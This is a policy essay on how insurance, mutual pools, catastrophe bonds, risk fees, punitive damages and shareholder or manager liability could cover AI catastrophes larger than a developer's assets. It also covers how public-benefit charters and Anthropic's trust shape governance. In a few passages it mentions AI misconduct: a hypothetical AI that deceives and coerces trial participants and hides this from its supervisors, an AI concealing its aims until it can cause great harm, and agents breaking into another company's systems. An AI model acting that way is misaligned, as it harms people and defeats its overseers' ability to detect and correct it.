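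The rule gives rivals a new reason to care about one another's safety. The $50 million measure that lowers the chance of a $2 trillion accident by 1 in 10,000 would save each of the five developers $10 million a year, or $50 million in total, which is just enough to pay for it. They would still have no reason to pay for the measure that reduces the harm from $2 trillion to $500 billion, because either amount would bankrupt them all.

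Friedman's argument is strongest for safety tools that other companies can copy. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million a year on a tool that lowers the chance of a $2 trillion accident by 1 in 10,000 at every company that uses it. Today the tool would save the developer only $10 million, so the developer would not build it. Under shared liability, building the tool and giving it to the other four companies would save the developer $50 million.

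Each rival's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests a formula based on each developer's computing power, model size and AI revenue, much as the agency that insures American bank deposits charges banks by formula. These figures measure how big a developer is more than how careful it is. A developer that added safeguards without shrinking its models would pay the same share.

Even a perfect formula would stop rewarding safety if the harm were large enough. With a share of only 10 percent, the safest rival would owe $190 billion of the $1.9 trillion that remained after the accident. That is almost twice what it had, so it would lose everything, just like the riskiest rival.

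Price-Anderson limits what companies owe for each reactor so that an accident does not ruin innocent ones. A limit of $10 billion for each AI rival would protect the four developers that had not caused the accident, but the victims would collect only $140 billion. The measure that makes the accident less likely would then save the five developers a combined $14 million a year, far less than its $50 million cost.

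Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, notes that the rule could be combined with private insurance, which would pay before the rivals had to. The rule would need liability law that works, because rivals have little to fear if courts rarely hold any developer responsible.

### A mutual insurer and catastrophe bonds

Developers could also agree in advance to insure one another. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a not-for-profit mutual owned by the leading developers. They expect the mutual to draw on ordinary insurers' expertise but not to get most of its money from them. Unlike a captive owned by one developer, a mutual brings in money from other companies. If five companies worth $100 billion each were equal members, they could split the bill for a $100 billion accident into payments of $20 billion, which each might survive. They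 could not cover a $2 trillion accident, because together they have only $500 billion.

Money to cover the damage could also come from investors with no connection to AI. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the money goes toward the damage and the investors lose that amount. Because the money is set aside in advance, it is available even if the developer goes bankrupt.

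The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of the investors' money each year. Investors usually want several times the expected loss for taking a risk they don't understand well, so the developer would pay them 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers suggests the cover could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

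The bonds would need a clear rule for when to pay. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. Paying when the industry's total AI losses exceed a set amount would avoid arguments over who caused them, but it would weaken each developer's reason to be careful. Investors might also demand a high return because an AI catastrophe would probably hurt their technology shares at the same time.

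Developers with better safety scores would pay investors less. AI Frontiers expects this to make even extinction less likely, but a developer paying $10 million a year can save at most that much by becoming safer, which would not cover a $50 million safety measure. Investors also know much less about the risk than developers do, according to Trout and colleagues, so someone would still have to assess it carefully. They estimate that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5 percent of the cyber insurance market.

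The table shows how much of the missing tail each arrangement would cover in the running example, if it paid after the company had spent its own $100 billion.

| Arrangement | Added money | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bonds at first | $500 million | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Catastrophe bonds later | $5 billion | 5% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Pool the size of Price-Anderson's | $16.3 billion | 14% | 3% | 0.9% |
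| Insurance up to a $200 billion cap | $100 billion | 51% | 15% | 5% |
| Four rivals lose everything | $400 billion | 81% | 35% | 14% |

When the tail is thickest (a = 0.5), even bankrupting the whole industry would leave 86 percent of the missing tail uncovered. In that case, these arrangements can make much difference only by making accidents less likely.

### Can a few similar companies watch one another?

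According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, nearly all the best-known cases in which insurers made their customers safer involved mutuals. Members of a mutual understand one another's work, and the mutual can fund safety research without a competing insurer taking the benefit.

The main example again comes from nuclear power. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by power companies, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. Trout describes a power company that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the unusual step of passing them to the company's board and the government regulator, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs.

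The nuclear mutual is an imperfect model for AI because it covers damage to its members' own plants, not harm to the public. A bad nuclear accident usually causes both kinds of harm, so protecting the plants also protects the neighbors. But if someone used an AI model to make a biological weapon, the developer's computers would be untouched, and a mutual that covered only its members' property would have no reason to prevent the attack.

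AI developers also compete much more directly than most power companies did in 1979. An inspector from a rival could learn methods worth billions of dollars. Friedman points out that many of the largest American law firms compete for clients and still insure one another through mutuals. He also suggests exempting safety agreements between developers from competition law. This would make cooperation easier, but developers might use the exemption to agree on standards that keep out new competitors, so a regulator would have to monitor the agreements.

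Developers who use similar methods can understand one another's systems more easily, but they are also more likely to all miss the same danger. In the earlier example, five companies each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, so there was a 41 percent chance that at least one would. If a mutual let the five decide by majority vote, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of wrongly approving the system would fall to 0.9 percent. If they all made the same mistakes, it would be 10 percent with or without the vote. Outside experts who used different methods would then help more than a sixth developer who used the same ones.

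A pool can also run short of money if its members share the same weaknesses. Insurance works best when many customers have separate accidents, so that those without losses in a given year can pay for those with them. After an accident at one nuclear plant, 94 other reactors remain and each owes only about 1 percent of the pool, whereas an AI mutual might have five members. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, so a single fault could cause losses across much of the economy.

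Even if the rivals' systems were sound, an accident could drive away their customers. If each of the four rivals lost half its value, Friedman's rule would raise $300 billion instead of $500 billion.

### A fee for harm nobody could pay for

Some harms are too large for any of these arrangements to cover. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that if AI caused human extinction, there would be nobody left to sue. A government could not pay for a harm of that size either.

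The state could charge for the risk in advance. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory government program for developers that train models above a certain size. Before each training run, a developer would pay a fee based on the harm the model might do. The government would then act as insurer of last resort. Trout argues that it already fills this role for free, because no government can credibly promise to abandon a vital industry or the victims of a disaster.

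In the running example, the developer pays for harm up to $100 billion itself, so a fair yearly fee is the expected harm above that amount. This missing tail is $1.8 billion a year when a = 0.5. A precaution that made every harm 10 percent less likely would save the developer $19 million a year without the fee and $199 million with it, which is as much as it would save society.

This result does not depend on the government paying anyone. The developer decides how careful to be by comparing the cost of a precaution with how much it would reduce the fee, which the developer pays whether or not an accident happens. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, meaning one equal to the harm an activity does to other people, and Trout accepts this description. A government can tax a danger without promising compensation, whereas a private insurer could not honestly charge for a payment it would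 never be able to make.

For the same reason, the government would not need to save the money. In the example, harm above $100 billion happens once in a thousand years on average and leaves victims with an average of $1.8 trillion unpaid. If the government saved $1.8 billion a year, it would need about a thousand years to build up that sum. Trout would spend the fees on safety research instead. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. Trout adopts a formula called quadratic financing, under which a project with $25 million from one developer would get nothing extra, while a project with $5 million from each of five developers would get another $100 million. This favors research that helps the whole industry, though one developer could cheat by posing as several.

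The fee must depend on how careful the developer is. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which compensates victims of American oil spills, raises most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. A careful oil company therefore pays the same tax per barrel as a careless one. Trout makes a similar criticism of the fees that the American government once charged nuclear plants, because those fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output.

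Trout's own proposal has some of the same weakness. It would base the fee on the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for the efficiency of the method. A developer could then lower its fee by training a smaller model, but adding safeguards would lower it only if the government also adjusted the fee for each developer's precautions.

### Setting the fee without knowing the probability

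The main objection is that nobody knows how likely these disasters are. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the lack of historical data the core difficulty in insuring AI, and a government has no more data than an insurer. The next table shows how much the yearly fee in the running example varies with the exponent and the limit on the largest possible harm.

| Largest possible harm | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
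|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $90,000 | $23 million | $430 million |
| $10 trillion | $99,000 | $46 million | $1.8 billion |
| $100 trillion | $100,000 | $69 million | $6.1 billion |

In all nine cases the yearly chance of harm above $1 billion is 1 percent, so the government could not use a count of accidents that large to decide whether to charge $90,000 or $6.1 billion.

Trout proposes using a scheme called the Bayesian Truth Serum to survey experts, including the developers. Each expert would estimate the risk and predict what the others will say. Experts would earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too.

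Developers would still want low fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. But a developer could then gain by exaggerating the danger of its rivals' models. Trout also proposes that independent experts far outnumber developers, which is a better protection.

Experts can answer honestly and still be wrong. In a 2023 survey cited by Friedman, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5 percent, while a tenth of the experts put it at 25 percent or more. Paying experts to answer honestly would not settle that disagreement. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

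*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers have been fairly good at pricing dangers they had thought of, even with little data, as with nuclear power. They have done badly with dangers they had not considered, such as terrorism on the scale of the September 11, 2001 attacks or the long business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic, which governments did not foresee either. A fee could therefore work reasonably well for known dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it would probably leave out some of the harm from a new technology.

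The lack of data is a weaker argument for charging nothing. A fee of zero is also an estimate, and it is certainly too low if there is any real chance of harm above the insolvency point. A roughly correct fee can still lead to better decisions. Even if the government charged half the correct fee, the $100 billion developer would take both of the earlier $50 million measures. The one that makes a $2 trillion accident less likely would save the developer $105 million a year, and the one that makes the accident less severe would save it $75 million a year. If the government charged a tenth of the correct fee, the developer would decline both.

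Charging too much also does harm. Suppose the government assumes that a = 0.5 and charges $1.8 billion, but the true exponent is 1 and the fee should have been $46 million. A developer would then give up a project worth $500 million a year, and society would be worse off. High fees would also burden small developers most. With the same tail and an insolvency point of $20 billion, the fair fee would be $1.9 billion a year, more than many start-ups could pay. Excluding them would be right if their models were as dangerous as those of the largest companies, but not if the government had overestimated the danger.

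## Liability rules that reach beyond the firm's assets

Holding a company liable for more of the harm it does cannot make it pay more than it has. Suppose the victims of the $100 billion company in the running example, with the thickest tail (a = 0.5), win only half of their lawsuits. The company then expects to pay about $95 million a year. If victims always won, it would expect to pay $190 million, but another $1.8 billion a year of expected harm would still go unpaid, because victims can't collect any more once the company's assets are gone.

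Multiplying the awards could even weaken the owners' incentive to limit harm. If courts made the company pay ten times the harm, it would expect to pay $530 million a year. But any accident that did more than $10 billion of harm would bankrupt it, so its owners would gain nothing from keeping a $100 billion accident down to $10 billion. Che and Spier (2008) make a similar point in *Strategic Judgment Proofing* about punitive damages, which are awards beyond the victim's loss. Such awards increase what a company pays mainly when the harm is small, which is the outcome society wants to encourage. They also give owners more reason to put their money out of reach.

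To reach the missing tail, the law has to collect earlier, while the company still has money, or collect from someone else.

### What developers owe today

Negligence governs most American accident cases, but strict liability applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for treating the development of the most advanced AI the same way. Judges could adopt that rule themselves, or a legislature could enact it.

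California's 2025 law relies on reporting, not liability. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in February at which Weil would again propose strict liability, so he evidently did not think the law had already changed. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive goes further by making software companies pay for injuries from defective products even if the companies were careful. It covers products sold after December 9, 2026.

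A victim may also be able to sue several companies, since one might build a model, another adapt it and a third sell it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that most American states let the victim collect the whole award from any liable company, which must then recover the other companies' shares from them. This helps if the seller is rich and the developer is not, but few sellers could pay for a catastrophe either.

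### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes charging developers after a near miss, an incident that caused harm small enough for the developer to pay for but could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would compensate the victims and pay punitive damages equal to the expected harm of the catastrophe it risked.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that releasing the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in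 punitive damages on top of the $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

The jury would estimate the danger as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer released the system. By the trial, the developer will probably have withdrawn it, and the remaining danger may be close to zero.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share:

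S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ).

N is the expected harm too large for the developer to pay for. Cₚ is the victim's own loss, and Cₜ is all the payable harm that the developer's conduct is likely to cause. Each participant in the trial suffered 1 percent of the payable harm and so receives 1 percent of the $2 billion.

The last fraction concentrates the charge on incidents that resemble the catastrophe. Eₚ measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10 percent. Eₐ is the average of Eₚ across all the payable harm. Suppose half of a developer's payable harm comes from bad legal advice, with an Eₚ of 0, and half from AI agents that break into computers, with an Eₚ of 1. Eₐ is then 0.5, so people who received bad advice get no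 punitive damages and victims of the break-ins get twice the basic amount.

The company in the running example does no harm in 99 years out of 100, so this rule can work only if the company also causes some small incidents. Suppose it has near misses that do $10 million of harm each. To make up for the losses the company never bears, punitive damages for these near misses must average $1.8 billion a year.

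| Average time between near misses | Punitive damages for each | Amount the company can pay | Share of the missing tail charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion | 100% |
| 10 years | $18 billion | $18 billion | 100% |
| 50 years | $90 billion | $90 billion | 100% |
| 100 years | $180 billion | $100 billion | 56% |
| 500 years | $900 billion | $100 billion | 11% |

The company can pay in full only if it has a near miss at least once every 55 years or so. Without the added small incidents, the only near misses would be accidents causing between $1 billion and $100 billion of harm. These happen about once in 111 years, so each would have to cost the company $200 billion, twice what it has. Even a charge of $90 billion would leave the owners with only $10 billion to lose in the next accident.

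If near misses are frequent and juries estimate the danger correctly, the developer has good reason to buy both of the $50 million measures described earlier. Making a $2 trillion accident less likely would lower the developer's punitive damages by an average of $190 million a year, and making it less severe would lower them by $150 million.

### Whether courts could set the amount

Juries would have to estimate tiny probabilities of events that have never happened. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem, and that a jury would at least know how a particular system failed. He suggests that researchers list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test how likely the system is to be capable of each one and how likely it would be to act on that capability. Adding up the expected harm gives a minimum, because the list will leave something out.

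A failed clinical trial may show that a system deceives people, but it shows little about whether the worst case would cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion. In the running example, that difference alone raises the missing tail from $430 million to $6.1 billion a year.

In the AXRP interview, Weil says juries only have to be right on average, since a developer responds to the damages it expects. This holds for small charges but not for ones close to the company's worth. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and the right charge is $90 billion, but half of juries set it at $30 billion and half at $150 billion. The average award is correct, but the company can pay only $100 billion of the larger one, so it pays $65 billion on average.

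Trout expects developers to find good lawyers a less risky investment than safety research. Developers could buy both, but success in court would reduce the financial benefit of safety measures. If lawyers could cut every punitive award by 90 percent, the first $50 million measure would save the developer only $29 million a year, including the $10 million it already saves, so the developer would decline it.

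Courts would also need to decide which harm is too large to pay for. Weil says insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, but he used a threshold of $1 trillion in his original paper. He would now start low and raise the threshold for a developer that proves it can buy more cover. With a threshold of $1 trillion, the $100 billion company would never be charged for harm between $100 billion and $1 trillion, which makes up $430 million of its $1.8 billion missing tail. With a threshold of $10 billion, it would pay for some harm twice, once in advance and again after an accident.

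American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could rarely prove. The Supreme Court also indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards much above nine times the victim's compensation would satisfy the constitutional right to due process. Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. With a limit of nine times, a near miss that did $10 million of harm could cost the company in the running example only $90 million in punitive damages instead of $3.6 billion. If the company had one such near miss every two years, it would pay for 2.5 percent of the missing tail.

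Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement. He prefers legislation because developers would know the rule before the first accident. But Trout thinks the proposal may violate the federal Constitution, which states cannot waive.

### Catastrophes without warning

Weil's formula makes it harder for a developer to reduce its bill by preventing small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. If near misses become half as frequent, the expected payable harm, Cₜ, also halves, and the charge for each near miss doubles. The company that paid $3.6 billion every two years would pay $7.2 billion every four, the same average as before.

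Weil accepts that a developer would escape the charge if it eliminated payable harm altogether. But it could save money without going that far, because once near misses are too rare for the company to pay the full charge, making them even rarer lowers its average payments. Going from one near miss every 50 years to one every 500 would cut those payments from $1.8 billion to $200 million a year, without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A developer could also try to conceal incidents, although a victim who stands to receive $20 million for a $100,000 injury has a strong reason to find a lawyer.

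Some catastrophes may come without any near miss. An AI system could hide its aims until it was able to do enormous harm, or terrorists could succeed with their first AI-designed weapon. Weil acknowledges that his rule would do little about such dangers, but he sees no strong reason to think that warnings will be rare. At least one kind of warning does occur, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, but a biological catastrophe may still come without one.

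Weil would also require developers to carry insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that they start paying when they release the model. This would help with developers who don't expect any near misses, but the limits on cover described earlier would still apply.

Other gaps in liability are unrelated to the size of the harm. Weil (2024) notes in *The limits of liability* that courts may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the victims' country, and that lawsuits have little influence on governments, which might take over the leading developers. Courts are also unlikely to hold a company responsible for harm it contributed to only indirectly, such as when it publishes a model, its rivals learn from it, and the resulting race leads another company to release something dangerous.

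### Charging shareholders

The law could instead collect from the company's owners, as Hansmann and Kraakman propose. In one of their examples, a wealthy investor owns 5 percent of a hotel company and two hoteliers with little money own the rest. A fire leaves $200 million of damages unpaid. The investor owes $10 million under their proportional rule, but could owe the whole $200 million under the rule for ordinary partnerships. The proportional rule is fairer to the investor, but if the hoteliers are bankrupt, the victims collect nothing from them.

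Shareholders might try to sell as soon as they heard about an accident, so Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owned the shares at the earliest of three moments: when victims sued, when managers learned that lawsuits were highly likely, or when the company dissolved without a successor. People who bought shares later would owe nothing for that accident, so trading could continue.

Hansmann and Kraakman thought that even a catastrophic judgment was unlikely to exceed about five times a company's value. At five times, someone with 5 percent of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would lose $25,000, and an institution with 0.2 percent of its assets there would lose 1 percent of them. But an accident that causes $2 trillion in damage at a $100 billion company is a loss of 20 times the company's value. The small investor would lose the entire $100,000, and the institution would lose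 4 percent of its assets.

Making large shareholders liable could substantially increase what victims of an AI accident recover. Alphabet owns more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares, at least 6 percent of the company at its early December price. If Anthropic did $2 trillion of harm and paid $240 billion from its cash, Alphabet would owe about $110 billion as its proportional share of the rest.

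American banks had a milder version of this rule from 1865 to 1932. Under double liability, shareholders of a failed bank could lose their investment and then owe up to the same amount again. *Limited Liability* (Carney 1998), a survey of research, reports that courts collected 50.8 percent of what they demanded from shareholders. Macey and Miller, who found this, considered it a success because many shareholders were probably bankrupt. This recovery rate is less encouraging for AI, since a catastrophe could also make a developer's shareholders poorer.

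Carney also describes American Express, whose shareholders had unlimited proportional liability until 1965. The company had as many as 25,000 shareholders, and its shares traded normally. This is good evidence against the claim that a stock market can't work without limited liability. It is weaker evidence about dangerous companies, because American Express mostly sold financial services such as traveler's checks and was unlikely to injure large numbers of people.

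The next table shows how much of the losses beyond the $100 billion company's assets its shareholders would cover if they paid once those assets ran out.

| Shareholders' payment | Added money | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double liability, 50.8 percent collected | $51 billion | 34% | 9% | 3% |
| Double liability, all collected | $100 billion | 51% | 15% | 5% |
| Total loss of five times their stake | $400 billion | 81% | 35% | 14% |
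| Total loss of 20 times their stake | $1.9 trillion | 96% | 65% | 39% |

The last row goes further than any insurance or industry pool described so far, but the money would be hard to collect. The law professor Joseph Grundfest argued that shares in dangerous companies would end up with people courts could not easily reach, such as foreign investors and small shareholders not worth suing. These investors would pay full price, so the share price would no longer reflect the danger. Carney replies that managers would still want to protect their own jobs, but they already have that motive under limited liability.

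Shareholders would also need some influence over a company for their liability to make it safer. Che and Spier point out that outside investors without that influence would demand a larger share of the company in return for the risk. The founder would keep a smaller share and have less reason to be careful. Hansmann and Kraakman expect managers to learn from the share price that a decision is dangerous, but investors can react to a 1 in 10,000 change in risk only if they find out about it.

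### Parent companies and controlling owners

If a subsidiary causes the harm, its parent is often the shareholder best able to pay. Suppose a company puts the activity in the running example (a = 0.5) into a subsidiary with $10 billion. The missing tail is then $1.94 billion a year. If a parent worth $1.77 trillion (SpaceX's value at its stock market debut) had to pay the rest, the missing tail would fall to $1.16 billion a year. This assumes the parent could raise its full market value after the accident, which is optimistic.

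American courts rarely hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries, and the *Bestfoods* decision described earlier confirmed that owning a polluting subsidiary is not enough to make a parent liable. Carney reports that some European courts will hold owners liable if they gave the company too little money at the start. In a well-known 1966 case, an American court refused to hold the owner of a taxi business liable on that ground alone, even though he had put his cabs into separate companies.

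A rule that applied only to parents owning all of a subsidiary would be easy to avoid. Hansmann and Kraakman note that the parent could sell 5 percent of the subsidiary to the public. It could also give the subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders, or hire an independent company to do the dangerous work. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to use outside contractors to ship its crude oil. Che and Spier report that after a spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the French company Elf Aquitaine gave up ownership of its oil before shipping it to American refineries.

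LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* would hold liable whoever actually controlled the company when it did wrong, even someone who owned no shares. Victims could usually collect through one lawsuit instead of suing thousands of shareholders. Under this rule, a billionaire founder who runs an AI developer might have to pay from his other wealth, which present law would protect. It would add little at a company that no single person or group controls, and founders could give up formal control while keeping their influence. Courts would then have to decide who was really in charge.

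### Paying victims before lenders

The law could also give accident victims first claim on the company's assets, ahead of its lenders and suppliers. This would bring in no outside money, but victims would get more of the company's assets. The victims of the small company described earlier collected $54 million of its $100 million in assets. With first claim, they would have collected all $100 million.

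The gain is proportionally smaller in a catastrophe. In the earlier example, where Anthropic has $240 billion in cash and its suppliers claim $300 billion, victims of a $2 trillion accident would collect $240 billion instead of $209 billion.

Che and Spier show that paying victims before lenders can also make a company less careful. Their example comes from New York taxi owners, who protected their medallions, the permits to operate a cab, by borrowing against them. An owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion that will bring in another $200. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. Taking care costs the owner $18 in effort and lowers the chance of an accident from 20 to 10 percent.

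If the lender has first claim, it can always recover its $300 from the medallion, so it charges no interest. The owner has $200 to lose, and he takes care because it saves him $20 on average. If victims have first claim, the lender gets nothing after an accident. Even if it expects the owner to be careful, it needs $333 back when there is no accident. The owner then has only $167 to lose, and care saves him $16.70, which is less than care costs.

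Leaving the law alone is worse, because the owner can borrow $500 against the medallion and the future income and spend the extra $200 on himself. He then has nothing to lose, and victims can't collect anything. Che and Spier therefore favor giving lenders first claim only up to the amount the business needs, here $300, and ranking any further loans behind victims' claims. In their model, any positive limit below $300 still works better than ranking victims ahead of all loans.

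The loss of care in this example depends on accidents being common. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 10,000, the lender would need only $300.03 back, and the owner would still have $199.97 to lose. Putting victims first would therefore hardly weaken a company's incentive to prevent rare catastrophes, and it would remove one reason to borrow too much.

If victims had first claim on a company's assets, lenders could avoid ranking behind them by owning the company's equipment and leasing it out instead of lending against it. One company already buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, so victims with first claim on Anthropic's assets could not take those chips. Companies can also sell their future income to a separate entity, as the singer David Bowie did with the revenue from his albums.

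A stricter rule would make lenders pay for the remaining harm out of their own money. In the taxi example, the lender would then need $389 back, which would leave the owner with only $111 to lose and even less reason to be careful. But if the lender can observe how careful the owner is and adjust its terms, as an insurer might, full lender liability leads to the right amount of care. A bank that lends to an AI developer would need much the same expertise as the developer's insurer, and the developer could avoid the rule by raising money from shareholders instead.

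### Personal liability for managers

American managers are generally liable for their subordinates' acts only if they took part in them, according to Carney, although some newer regulatory laws also punish managers who fail to supervise. *Berle's Vision Beyond Shareholder Interests* proposes that bankers bear some personal liability if their firms fail. One version would use assessable stock, shares whose owners can be required to put in more money.

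Managers' wealth would pay for very little of a catastrophe. Ten executives with $1 billion each would add $10 billion to the $100 billion company's resources, and that addition would cover 0.5 percent of the missing tail with a = 0.5. The stronger argument for holding managers liable is that they make the decisions and can spend the shareholders' money on safety.

But the threat of personal liability would be small for a rare accident. An executive with $50 million to lose expects to lose $5,000 a year from a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe. If her bonus is 0.1 percent of profits, a safety measure that removed the danger but cost the firm $50 million a year would reduce her bonus by $50,000 a year. She might still approve it because she feared financial ruin, but that fear would give her no reason to approve a measure that only made the accident less severe and still left her ruined.

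Managers could also become too cautious about ordinary business risks. Unlike shareholders with many investments, they often have their job and much of their savings tied to one company. They might demand higher pay, buy insurance or move their wealth into trusts. In a 2003 survey of people with more than $1 million, cited by Che and Spier, 35 percent had a plan to protect their assets, up from 17 percent in 2000.

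## Public-benefit charters and mission trusts

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its charter may lead directors to consider harm that the company will never pay for, but it provides no money for victims. Insurance, fees and liability rules, by contrast, are meant to make someone pay for more of the harm. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations. Each also answers to a separate body, a trust at Anthropic and a foundation at OpenAI, which is supposed to make the directors take the public purpose seriously.

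### How much directors would have to care

Suppose directors count the company's own loss in full and add a fraction, w, of the harm above its insolvency point, K. They then choose the level of care that minimizes the cost of care plus

E[min(H, K)] + w × E[max(H − K, 0)].

If w is 0, they care only about the company. If w is 1, they count all the harm, as society would.

Making a $2 trillion accident less likely by 1 in 10,000 saves the $100 billion company $10 million a year and saves other people $190 million. The directors will pay $50 million for this if 10 + 190w is at least 50, where w is the weight they give to other people's losses relative to the company's. That requires a w of about 0.21. Reducing the accident's harm to $500 billion saves the company nothing and saves other people $150 million, so the directors will pay $50 million for that once w reaches one third.

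Much smaller weights would also make a difference. The next table uses the earlier example, in which each $20 million a year spent on care halves the chance of a $2 trillion accident.

| Weight w | Yearly spending on care | Yearly chance of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.05 | $60 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 0.15 | $80 million | 1 in 16,000 |
| 0.3 | $100 million | 1 in 32,000 |
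| 0.65 | $120 million | 1 in 64,000 |

Directors who cared about other people's losses 5 percent as much as the company's own would halve the chance of the accident. They would count the $1.9 trillion of harm the company can't pay for as a loss of $95 billion, almost as much as the company is worth. A law requiring insurance could get the same result only if someone were willing to sell at least $60 billion of cover.

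A charter also helps most when the tail is thick, which is where insurance helps least. In the running example, a w of 0.1 raises the yearly loss that the directors consider from $190 million to $370 million with the thickest tail (a = 0.5), but only from $56 million to $61 million with a = 1, and hardly at all with a = 2.

Even a w of 1 would not make up for the overconfidence described earlier, however.

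### What Delaware law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so a board with a w of 0.01 and a board with a w of 1 could both claim to have struck a balance.

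Courts would rarely second-guess how directors of a public benefit corporation balance competing interests. Directors meet their duties if a decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest unless it would in an ordinary company. If a director has no conflict, even a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, unless the certificate provides otherwise. This matters because a company can protect directors from damages for honest mistakes, but not for disloyalty.

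Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2 percent. At Anthropic's early December value of about $1.6 trillion, 2 percent would cost $32 billion, while $2 million buys roughly 16,500 shares. Going public therefore made it far easier for a charity or a few worried employees to bring a case. But they would still have to show that the board failed to meet a lenient legal standard, and a shareholder suing on the company's behalf must generally have owned stock when the board made the decision. Investors who think the board cares too much about the public could sue under the same rule.

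People outside the company have no such right. Under the Delaware Code, the charter gives directors no duty to anyone because of their interest in the public benefit or the company's conduct. Accident victims can still sue the company for damages, but its assets limit what they can collect.

The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its purpose. The board chooses the goals and the standards for measuring them. The report does not have to be public and no outsider has to check it, though the certificate can require both.

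Directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion, and can defend most safety spending as good for the business in the long run. A public benefit charter matters more for spending that will never benefit shareholders. A clear example is a measure that reduces a $2 trillion harm to $500 billion, since either harm would bankrupt the company.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

A charter that allows directors to protect the public does not help much if shareholders can replace them for doing so. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how Anthropic added a trust to the basic legal form, giving the trustees a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect some of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to have the right "accountability and incentives"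 when their decisions would affect people far beyond the company. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board in April 2026.

The stock market listing in November changed this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust still elects and removes a majority of the board. But a new share, Class F, gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder who stays has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of the seven can outvote all the other shareholders on those matters.

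The trust's majority on the board depends on a director it cannot appoint alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust and the shareholders each elect three of the seven directors. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* If the founders and the trust disagreed about safety, the trust could count on only three of the seven votes.

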